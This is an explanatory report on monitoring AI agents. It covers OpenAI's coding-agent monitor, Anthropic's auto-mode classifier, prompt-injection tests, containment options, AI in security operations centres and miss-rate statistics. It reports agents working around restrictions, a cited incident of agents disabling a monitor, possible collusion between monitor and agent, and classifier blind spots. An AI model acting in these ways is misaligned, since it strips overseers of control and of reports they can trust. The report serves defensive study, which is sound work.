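OpenAI uses a language model to check its employees' coding agents. These agents are sensitive because some can reach internal systems and inspect the code of the safeguards around them. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), by March the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and tool call results. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and sent suspicious cases to people to investigate.

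About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as a model coherently scheming against its users. The agents' main fault was being too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, especially when the request's wording encouraged it. In one case, OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had contributed to the problem, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

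These figures don't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. The company said it could not yet measure the miss rate confidently on ordinary traffic. In a separate test, in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, the monitor made no errors, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real work in several respects. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly from unusual or local setups, where an agent might also behave unusually.

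One objection is that OpenAI was using its newest model to monitor agents built on similar models. If such models began to scheme, the monitor might not report it. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team agreed that this was a concern and said the company needed to measure collusion. But the team preferred its most capable models as the main monitors, because the problem it mostly saw was agents fixating on completing the task, or on appearing to. It also used several monitors, including older models, to review each trajectory.

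This is a reasonable answer about deliberate collusion, for which there was no evidence at the time. It is less convincing about blind spots that the agent and monitor share unintentionally. If both the refund agent and its monitor treat a badly delayed parcel as lost, the monitor will approve the lamp refund. An older model from the same developer may well have learned to do the same. A monitor from another developer should reduce this risk, and the retailer can test for it by giving the monitor some past mistakes to judge.

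OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, describes a more elaborate system. It includes probes that examine the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI evaluates these layers with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. Any monitor also has to run where the agent can't alter it. The need for this became clearer after Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported on incidents at the company.

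### Automated approval at Anthropic

In Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic uses a language model to approve or block actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing those inside the user's project need no special approval. Most other actions go to the model, a classifier that decides whether the user authorised them. Its first stage is fast, answers only yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully.

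| Stage | Proper actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false positives but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Lack of consent also makes the camera and lamp refunds improper, and it seems harder to detect than danger.

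The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the tool results because they may contain prompt injections. The company also found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving them out works well for coding, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous by itself. It would fail in the lamp example, because the only evidence that the parcel was late is in a tool result. The retailer's monitor would need to include the courier's page in its input, ideally fetched separately and labelled as untrusted.

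An outside test found much higher error rates for the same feature. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios, such as cancelling a job or deleting old code branches. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of 111 proper actions, or 19.8%. Among the actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was still 70.3%, so the exemptions for routine actions explain only some of the misses.

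As besthub.dev points out, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The experimenters put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and varied how clearly the request distinguished them, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary sessions. Operators who give vague instructions should expect results closer to the experiment's. A language model did the first round of labelling in the experiment, and it is often debatable whether a vague request covers a particular action.

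Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same commands caught 13.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at risk. The safety company Apollo Research also inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve it. In a set that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, which suggests that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

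Another firm, commissioned by Anthropic, compared auto mode with Auto-review, the equivalent feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

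### Checking before or after the action

A check before an action can prevent harm, but it delays every action and can use only the trajectory up to that point. A check afterwards can use the whole session and its results, but the action may already be irreversible. OpenAI's March monitor ran afterwards. A review within 30 minutes can catch an agent that goes wrong slowly over a day, but it would have been too late to prevent the loss of the PocketOS database, which took nine seconds.

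The choice should therefore depend on how long a mistake remains reversible. Checking afterwards is enough if staff can still undo the action when the review ends, as with an edited draft. Payments and permanent deletions need a check beforehand. If the retailer holds refunds in its two-hour queue, a monitor that takes 30 minutes can still prevent the lamp refund, even though the agent has already finished the conversation.

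Running a slow model on every action would take a lot of time and computation, so several designs use a faster check first. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that makes a plan once per task, using only the trusted objective and the list of available tools. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that don't fit. Agent-Sentry, described in the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combines a baseline of past runs with a rule about sensitive values and uses a model only for ambiguous cases. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of proper runs through.

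The reasoning model can't correct the first check's misses, because it receives only the actions that check flags. The lamp refund fits any sensible plan for a refund, so the model would never receive it. The retailer could also send the model a random sample of unflagged refunds, along with every refund for which the courier's page doesn't contain the word "lost".

### Stopping an agent without making things worse

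Once a check finds a problem, the operator has several possible responses.

| Response | What happens to the refund agent | When it is suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | One refund waits for a person or a slower check | The facts are unclear and the refund can wait |
| Block | One refund fails and the agent continues | The refund clearly breaks a rule |
| Pause | The agent finishes its current refund but starts no others | Several refunds look wrong |
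| Revoke | The agent's credentials stop working | The agent ignores a pause, or somebody may have stolen a key |
| Roll back | Staff reverse what the agent has done | The damage has already happened |

An action can become improper while it is on hold. If an employee sends the customer a replacement lamp during the two-hour hold, the refund is no longer correct. The gate should therefore check the order again before it releases the money.

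An agent may respond to a block by looking for another way to reach its goal. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for each refusal and tells it to find a safer approach instead of getting around the restriction. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the program. Anthropic notes that letting the agent continue after a refusal also makes false positives tolerable, since each usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. As with refund totals, the retailer should count refusals per order as well as per session.

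Stopping an agent abruptly can cause damage. Wang, Singhal and colleagues give the example of a monitor that halts a trading agent after it has bought shares but before it has made a second trade to offset their risk, which leaves the bank exposed to a fall in the price. A monitor that halts the agent because the first trade looks risky could therefore leave the bank with more risk than if it had let both trades go through.

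The refund agent has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it pays a customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the retailer stops it between those two steps, the order still appears not to have been refunded, and another copy of the agent, or an employee answering the customer's next complaint, may pay again. The retailer can avoid this by marking the order "refund in progress" before the payment and using the same call number for any retry. After a stop, someone needs to check every order marked this way against the payment provider's records.

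MI9 has four levels of containment, meant to avoid stopping an agent abruptly. The lightest increases monitoring and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions. The second lets the agent finish its current task but not plan new ones. The third removes certain tools or makes them read-only. The strictest moves the agent to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but false results, so that investigators can watch what it does. MI9 terminates the agent completely only when these levels fail to contain a critical violation.

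Letting an agent finish its current task is sensible only if the task is harmless. An agent that is deleting a database should stop immediately, even if that leaves the database in a mess. Isolating an agent that talks to customers also requires care. If the refund tool falsely reports success, the agent will tell people their money is on its way, so the retailer would have to hold the agent's messages too.

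Revoking the agent's credentials is the most forceful way to stop it, but existing tokens can keep working after the revocation. The retailer should therefore also block the connection to the payment provider, which stops all forty copies at once. Genuine customers will then be waiting for refunds, so employees need another way to send urgent ones.

Before rolling anything back, staff should stop the agent and save its trajectory. Otherwise the agent may repeat the mistake while they are correcting it, or restoring the system may erase the evidence. Restoring the whole order system to its state before the lamp refund would also erase every genuine order placed since. Restoring individual records is usually better, but it requires a log of what each one contained before the change. The retailer can ask the customer to return the $90 if the lamp arrives, but letting them keep the money may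 cost less.

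## Why human analysts are being removed and what people must still review

When a gate holds a refund or a monitor raises an alert, somebody has to decide what to do next. In large companies, security alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them and responds to attacks. Companies are now handing much of this team's work to AI agents.

### The work of a security operations centre

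Hubbard (2026), writing for the SANS Institute, lists five things every security operations center (SOC) does: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the resulting alerts (decide which ones matter), investigate the ones that matter, and respond to real attacks. Ordinary software has long done most of the collection and detection, while people did most of the rest.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. When an alert reported contact with a suspicious internet address, an analyst looked up the address's reputation, searched the logs for the campus computer involved, traced its owner and wrote a report. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system into the next, and only a small part of their time deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

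| Step | What an analyst does | What AI can now do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting alerts | Picks out those worth attention | Ranks alerts and dismisses some |
| Gathering context | Looks up addresses, devices and users | Runs the same searches |
| Investigating | Works out what happened | Chooses further searches and proposes a verdict |
| Closing cases | Writes and signs a report | Drafts the report, or closes the case itself |
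| Responding | Isolates a computer or disables an account | Recommends the response, or carries it out |

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 practitioners use AI tools, but only 36% have them in a defined workflow. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst. Among respondents whose SOC uses AI, 57% still have a person review every verdict before closing a case. Another 30% let AI carry out low-risk responses by itself, 13% let it carry out medium-risk ones, and none reported full autonomy.

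### Too many alerts

The most common reason for removing people is the number of alerts. Help Net Security's *Why SOCs are moving toward autonomous security operations in 2026* puts it at over 4,000 a day for an average mid-sized company. At 15 minutes each, 4,000 alerts would take 1,000 hours a day and need 125 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends would raise that to 175 employees, not counting cover for holidays. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which a security vendor sponsored, has a similar calculation in which 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts.

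The 15-minute figure is an assumption, though a fair one for simple cases. The three analysts who used the university's AI tool most had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 to 20 minutes by hand. Respondents to Kohgadai's survey reported a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. The 4,000 figure is harder to defend, because the article is promotional and gives no source for it. In Kohgadai's survey, the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, and a few very large ones pulled the mean up to nearly 1,000.

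| Alerts a day | Analysts needed at 15 minutes each | Analysts needed at 45 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 94 |
| 4,000 | 125 | 375 |

A typical company could review every alert by hand, but doing so would be expensive, and most companies don't. Kohgadai's respondents leave 28% of their alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

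Better filtering would also reduce the work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI triage on 1,247 alerts. A rule that fires whenever somebody successfully logs in to a mail server produced 433 of them, and none of those belonged to an attack. Switching off that rule would have cut the workload by 35% without any AI. But an attacker with a stolen password also logs in successfully, so it would be safer to keep the alerts for logins from unfamiliar places. CrowdStrike reduces 14 million possible detections a day to about 36,000 customer notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. These totals don't show how many real attacks the company filtered out.

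AI agents are making the problem of alert volume worse. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that agents trigger possible detections at 2.5 times the rate of people.

### Attackers who move in minutes

The newest figures on attack speed appeared in 2026 and mostly describe attacks from 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 cases.

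| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time before one criminal group hands access to another | 22 seconds | Over 8 hours (2022) | Kutscher |
| Average breakout time | 29 minutes | Not given | CrowdStrike |
| Time to data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions | 72 minutes | 285 minutes (a year before) | KBI.Media |
| Median time an intruder is present before detection | 14 days | 11 days (2024) | Kutscher |

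The 22-second hand-off time gets the most attention but is the least useful of these figures. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. They are fast because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. The second group still has to do its damage after that, so a defender has longer than 22 seconds to respond.

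Breakout time is a better test of whether people are fast enough, and often they aren't. In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waited a median of 23 minutes before an analyst picked it up, and the investigation took another 45 minutes. The average intruder in CrowdStrike's data would have reached a second computer long before the analyst finished.

Speed is a good reason to automate the first response, such as cutting a laptop off from the network. Staff can reconnect the laptop in minutes if the alarm was false, and a fixed rule can often disconnect it without a language model. Speed is a poor reason to let AI close alerts, because wrongly closing one gives the intruder more time. It also matters less in the many attacks that nobody notices for weeks. The median time before detection was 122 days in espionage cases and those involving North Korean IT workers, and a fast response only helps once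 somebody has found the intruder.

Speed is a stronger argument when the danger comes from a company's own agents, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### Cost and the shortage of staff

Practitioners in Crowley's survey most often named a lack of skilled staff as their biggest challenge, although only 14% chose it. A separate survey of 69 security leaders found that staffing was also the main limit on what they could fund, because of headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff. So part of the shortage comes from companies deciding not to pay for more analysts.

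AI seems to save labour. In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of AI users said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But the savings aren't automatic, since 46% of the AI users that tried to build their own tools had abandoned or replaced them, or never got them into production.

The evidence on jobs comes mostly from companies that sell AI for security, and it is hard to reconcile:

- Mitra, in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, writing for Splunk, cites research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 56% of organisations believed they could have a fully autonomous SOC within three years. In the same research, 84% called their present approach AI-assisted or AI-augmented. Mitra gives no sample size.
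- Omdia also surveyed 500 security professionals for Rapid7. In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 92% say AI enhances analysts rather than replacing them, and 41% worry about relying on it too much.
- Abnormal AI, another company that worked with Omdia, reports that 96% of security leaders have no plans to cut staff because of AI.
- In Kohgadai's survey, 57% expect AI to change people's roles without changing their number, and 9% expect the team to grow.

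There would be little reason to pay for a fully autonomous SOC that kept the same number of staff, so perhaps many respondents take "autonomous" to mean that AI handles the routine alerts. SecurityWeek's *Is The SOC Obsolete, And We Just Haven't Admitted It Yet?* cites a report by Anton Chuvakin and Oliver Rochford, who found that AI helps analysts but rarely replaces them or resolves incidents by itself.

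Companies can also shrink a team without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 security workers in the US and UK by Swimlane, which sells security automation. Many respondents expect entry-level jobs to become harder to get, according to *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026). So far, companies seem to be removing people from particular steps more than cutting staff.

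### How well AI sorts alerts

Four recent studies give some idea of what happens when AI does this work.

| Study | Sample | Accuracy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 alerts, AI alone | Five common designs missed 40–70% of attack alerts; a new design missed 3.1% | Not compared with people |
| *SIR-Bench* | 794 cases, AI alone | Missed 2.9% of real incidents; wrongly flagged 26.6% of harmless cases | Not compared with people |
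| Bono | 167 analysts, 25 emails each | F1 score, which combines missed threats and false alarms, rose from 0.53 to 0.93 | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many threats found per minute |
| Banstola and colleagues | 108 tickets, six analysts | Not independently checked | Two of the three main users were faster than their own estimates for manual work |

In Tsegai and colleagues' test, AI agents built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, investigated each alert by searching a company's logs. The simplest of the five designs, which made a few searches and then answered, did best. All five tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. When no search returned anything, four of them dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 25 verdicts but changed 132 from right to wrong.

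The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the test covers a very narrow range of attacks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts without a false alarm, which beats AIDA, although nobody would have known this beforehand. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), which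 reviews 87 core studies, calls for benchmarks that better represent real working conditions.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) compares its agent's 97.1% detection rate with 85–90% for human analysts. The human range is an estimate from general experience, and no analyst worked on the same cases.

The best evidence about people working with AI is Microsoft's randomised trial of its own agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups. The first worked without AI. The second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the suspicious emails listed first. The third got the emails in the same order but wasn't told about the agent.

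Analysts using AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. About 83% of the gain came from skipping emails that the agent had judged harmless, which the product closes without human review. The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was true on the 93 emails in the original collection. When the queue contains more malicious emails and the agent misses a fifth of them, the gain falls to 3.1 times, with no significant change in the share of malicious emails caught.

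### People who approve without looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. Bono measured it by giving analysts some false verdicts with plausible explanations.

| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Not malicious", correct | Also judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
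| "Malicious", wrong | Also judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. The analysts still checked the agent's alarms, but they were much too willing to believe it when it called an email safe. Each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had called safe, and it always came after the emails marked malicious. The group without AI saw the emails in random order, so the order may explain part of the gap between the groups.

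The university analysts behaved similarly. They reused text from the AI's draft in 91% of the 108 reports and sent the AI a follow-up message in only 17 cases. The published counts imply that they lowered eight of the AI's 30 "malicious" verdicts but accepted all 38 "benign" ones. They may have been right every time, but nobody independently reinvestigated the cases to find out. They weren't careless either. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the AI had invented it.

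Approving commands seems to be even harder. The paid testers in the Anthropic study described earlier missed most of the dangerous commands, so an approval button may give an operator very little protection.

Analysts who never saw an agent's verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared. Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails an agent has judged harmless, because they will mostly agree with it. That may be right if they see its verdict first. A company can get independent reviews by sending people a random sample of closed cases with the AI's verdict hidden.

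Reviewers also need evidence they can check quickly. The university's analysts hardly used the AI until the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The tool captured these directly from the source, so the language model couldn't make them up. In the last four weeks, the analysts used it on almost half the SOC's tickets. Other changes during the same months may also have increased its use.

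### The case for keeping analysts

The research firm Gartner titled one of its reports *There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*. Its analyst Pete Shoard argues in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that complete automation would need flawless accuracy, and that this is unobtainable. Human analysts don't meet that standard either. In Bono's trial, those working without AI missed about a fifth of the malicious emails, and more than half of the emails they flagged were harmless. "Never" is also a bold prediction to have made in early 2025, given how much AI has improved since.

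A better objection is that AI repeats its mistakes. If one analyst wrongly dismisses a certain kind of alert, a colleague may catch the next one, but if a company uses a single model for everything, an attacker who finds something it dismisses can use the same trick again. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all five designs ran on the same model, and 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past every design. Another 167 got past some designs but not others. Changing how the model investigates therefore helps, and a second system could reduce the problem without removing it.

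Analysts also know things that nobody has written down. Chuvakin, who works at Google Cloud, called this "tribal knowledge" at a Gartner conference that Cybersecurity Dive covered in 2025. In the university study, the AI did not reach a confident verdict on 15 alerts for connections through a tunnelling service. Such connections look suspicious in an office, but the analysts closed the alerts because students often run these services on their own devices. The analysts could add this to the AI's instructions, but only because they already knew it.

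That person usually learned by doing routine work. Gartner predicts that 75% of SOC teams will lose basic analysis skills by 2030 and that a third of senior roles will be vacant by 2028, according to Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*. These are forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. The university gave its AI only to analysts with at least six months' experience because they would be less likely to miss its mistakes. If beginners never investigate an alert by hand, it's unclear where the next group of competent reviewers will come from.

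Supporters of automation reply that analysts can spend the time they save on harder and more interesting work. One university analyst said the AI left more time to go into depth. A company can also keep some routine alerts for beginners to investigate without AI. This adds little work if the company uses the same alerts as its hidden-verdict sample and has an experienced analyst check the beginners' answers.

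### The replacements need checking too

An agent that replaces an analyst needs access to do the job, so it is one more non-human identity, and often a more dangerous one than the agents it watches. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (July 2026) describes an agent that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. Such an agent could lock a whole department out of its email.

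A security agent also reads text that attackers write, such as email subjects, file names and web addresses in logs. A prompt injection in any of these might cause it to close an alert or disable the wrong account. Even without an attack, an error could do harm. If a security agent at the invented retailer mistook a busy day of refunds for evidence of a stolen key and revoked the key, all forty copies of the refund agent would stop issuing refunds.

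At the Gartner conference, the analyst Dennis Xu proposed using "agents to monitor agents" because employees may never keep up with the number being built. This may well be necessary, but each monitoring agent also needs an owner, limits, records and something to check it. Using more agents of the same kind for that check only postpones the problem.

The problem becomes manageable if each checker has less power than the agent it checks. The university's AI had read-only access, so a failed run wasted an investigation but didn't change any system. It could still have leaked private data, which is one reason the researchers ran the model on the university's own hardware. A company can let a read-only agent investigate, let a small, fixed program carry out a few reversible responses, and have a person approve anything else. The last check on an agent should then be something like a hard limit,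 an outside record or a person who looks at the evidence, rather than another language model.

### Deciding what people review

People have too little time to review everything and do it badly when they try, so an operator has to choose what they review. The procedure proposed below follows from the evidence above, but no study has tested it as a whole. It applies to actions that the specification permits, since a gate should block the others. The law may require human review of some decisions whatever the procedure suggests.

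1. **Reversibility.** Ask whether staff could completely undo the action, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time.
2. **Possible loss.** Estimate the damage if every copy of the agent repeated the mistake until somebody noticed. The cost of one action can be misleadingly small.
3. **Novelty.** Check whether the case contains anything the specification doesn't mention, or whether the model, instructions or tools have changed since the last tests.

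If an action is reversible and the possible loss is small, the agent can proceed and people can check a sample of such actions afterwards. If it is hard to reverse but a cap limits the loss, the operator should add a delay and an automated check. If it is hard to reverse and the loss could be large, a person should approve it first, through a channel the agent can't use. A new kind of action should get the next stricter treatment until people have reviewed enough similar ones.

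For the refund agent, this gives the following results.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Possible loss | Novel? | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the order in a customer's complaint | There is nothing to undo | Small, if the tool shows only that customer's order | No | None for each look-up |
| Refund $60 for a parcel the courier lists as lost | Easily during the two-hour hold, but rarely afterwards | Up to $2,000 an hour under the shared cap | No | A random 5%, during the hold |
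| Refund $150 for a kettle whose order shows a second shipment | The same | The same | Yes | An employee checks each one before release |
| Refund $520 for a lost camera | Rarely, once the money has gone | $520 each, and more if there is fraud | No | An employee approves each one |
| Close a complaint without paying | Yes, if somebody notices | Many customers lose money they are owed | No | A random 20%, with the agent's decision hidden |

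The retailer should sample closed complaints more heavily than ordinary refunds, because closing a complaint, like dismissing a security alert, gives nobody a reason to look again. Some customers will complain a second time, but others will give up. Closing a complaint otherwise looks like the safest of these actions after the look-up, since no money leaves the retailer and staff can reopen the case.

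When reviewing the samples, an employee should see the customer's message, the order record and the courier's page, and decide what the customer is owed before seeing what the agent did. For the camera, the approval screen could ask the employee to enter the correct amount instead of showing $520 beside a button. This takes longer, but the employee has to read the case to do it.

Suppose the agent sends or proposes 150 refunds a day and closes another 100 complaints without paying. If six refunds exceed $200 and ten others have something unfamiliar in the order, the employee reviews those 16, plus about seven of the remaining refunds and 20 of the closed complaints. At five minutes each, these 43 cases take about three and a half hours. Reviewing all 250 would take nearly 21 hours. If the number of unfamiliar cases suddenly doubles, the retailer should bring in another reviewer or let some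 refunds wait, because an employee who has to rush will probably start approving cases without reading them.

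## Measuring how well the checks work

Suppose the retailer's employee reviews 20 of the 100 complaints closed each day for a month and finds no mistakes. The agent may have made none, the employee may have overlooked some, or all the mistakes may be in the 80 complaints a day that nobody read. A report of "no violations found" means little until the retailer knows its miss rate, the share of improper actions that its checks fail to flag.

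The false positive rate, the share of proper actions wrongly flagged, is much easier to measure than the share of improper actions missed, because a miss produces no alert to count. Nearly all actions are proper, so staff can count the false alerts in a day and divide by the number of actions.

### Why most alerts are false

A hypothetical company's agents carry out a million actions a day, 10 of them improper. Its monitor catches 95% of improper actions and has a false positive rate of 1.2%, the rate reported for the gate Aegis. On an average day, the monitor catches 9.5 improper actions and flags about 12,000 proper ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and roughly one alert in 12 would be real.

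The share of alerts that are real is called precision:

precision = cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is the share of all actions that are improper, c is the share of improper actions that the monitor catches, and f is the false positive rate. When π is tiny, precision depends far more on f than on c. Catching all 10 improper actions instead of 9.5 would barely change it.

For the same reason, a monitor's precision in a test is a poor estimate of its precision in real use if failures are much more common in the test. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of one monitor's alerts were real in a test where 8.1% of runs were bad. With the same error rates, only about one alert in 5,900 would be real at the invented company. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a monitor on a set of runs, 87% of which had failed, and 98% of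 its flags were correct. They calculate that this would fall to 6% if only 1% of runs failed.

The invented company has several ways to reduce the number of false alarms. The table assumes that each alert takes five minutes to review.

| Arrangement | Improper actions caught a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor, 1.2% false positives | 9.5 | 12,000 | 1 in 1,260 | 1,000 hours |
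| One monitor, 0.01% false positives | 9.5 | 100 | 1 in 12 | 9 hours |
| The 1.2% monitor, then a second check that dismisses 99% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 8.6 | 120 | 1 in 15 | 11 hours |
| The 1.2% monitor on 20,000 payments only, if these include all 10 improper actions | 9.5 | 240 | 1 in 26 | 21 hours |

The first arrangement would need 125 reviewers a day. Naagarajan and Streif recommend choosing the alert threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle, and using a monitor like theirs to rank runs for review. A stricter threshold usually means more misses, so the company should measure the miss rate at the threshold it uses.

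A second check that can dismiss alerts adds its own misses to those of the first. Adding a gate that can block actions on its own can instead reduce misses, because an improper action has to get past every gate. If two gates each miss 5% of improper actions and their misses are unrelated, 0.25% get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 5% do. Testing the gates separately can't distinguish these cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a result that, when failures may be related in any way, testing the parts separately has no advantage over testing the whole. The company should give both gates the same cases and count how many get past both.

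### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer finds no violations in n independent random samples of actions, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, provided the reviewer would have recognised every violation. This is because, if a share p of actions are violations, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n.

The retailer's employee reviewed 600 complaints in the month, so up to 0.5% of the agent's 3,000 closures, or 15, could be wrong. If reviewers miss a share m of the violations they read, the bound becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). An employee who misses half of them can rule out only error rates above 1%, or 30 wrong closures.

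Showing that a failure is rare takes a very large sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 trials without a violation, or about 600,000 if reviewers miss half the violations. At five minutes each, 300,000 reviews take 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of one person's work. When failures are this rare and serious, limiting what its agents can do protects a company better than reviewing more trials.

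Smaller samples can still detect more common failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a 520-prompt test has only a 0.5% chance of finding none, according to Kaur. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so finding none is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. Aegis's false positive rate of 1.2% came from 500 harmless calls, far too few to establish a rate of 0.01%. That would take about 30,000 harmless actions with no false alarms.

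A reported zero is also hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. One developer counted repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. A reported "0%" of 1,000 trials could also be four violations, rounded down.

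### When samples are not independent

If the retailer draws each complaint at random from the whole month, the 3/n rule holds for that month even if the agent's mistakes come in bunches. The rule fails if the employee reviews 25 complaints in a row from one morning to save time. Those complaints may all concern the same delayed lorry, in which case the agent probably handled them all correctly or all wrongly.

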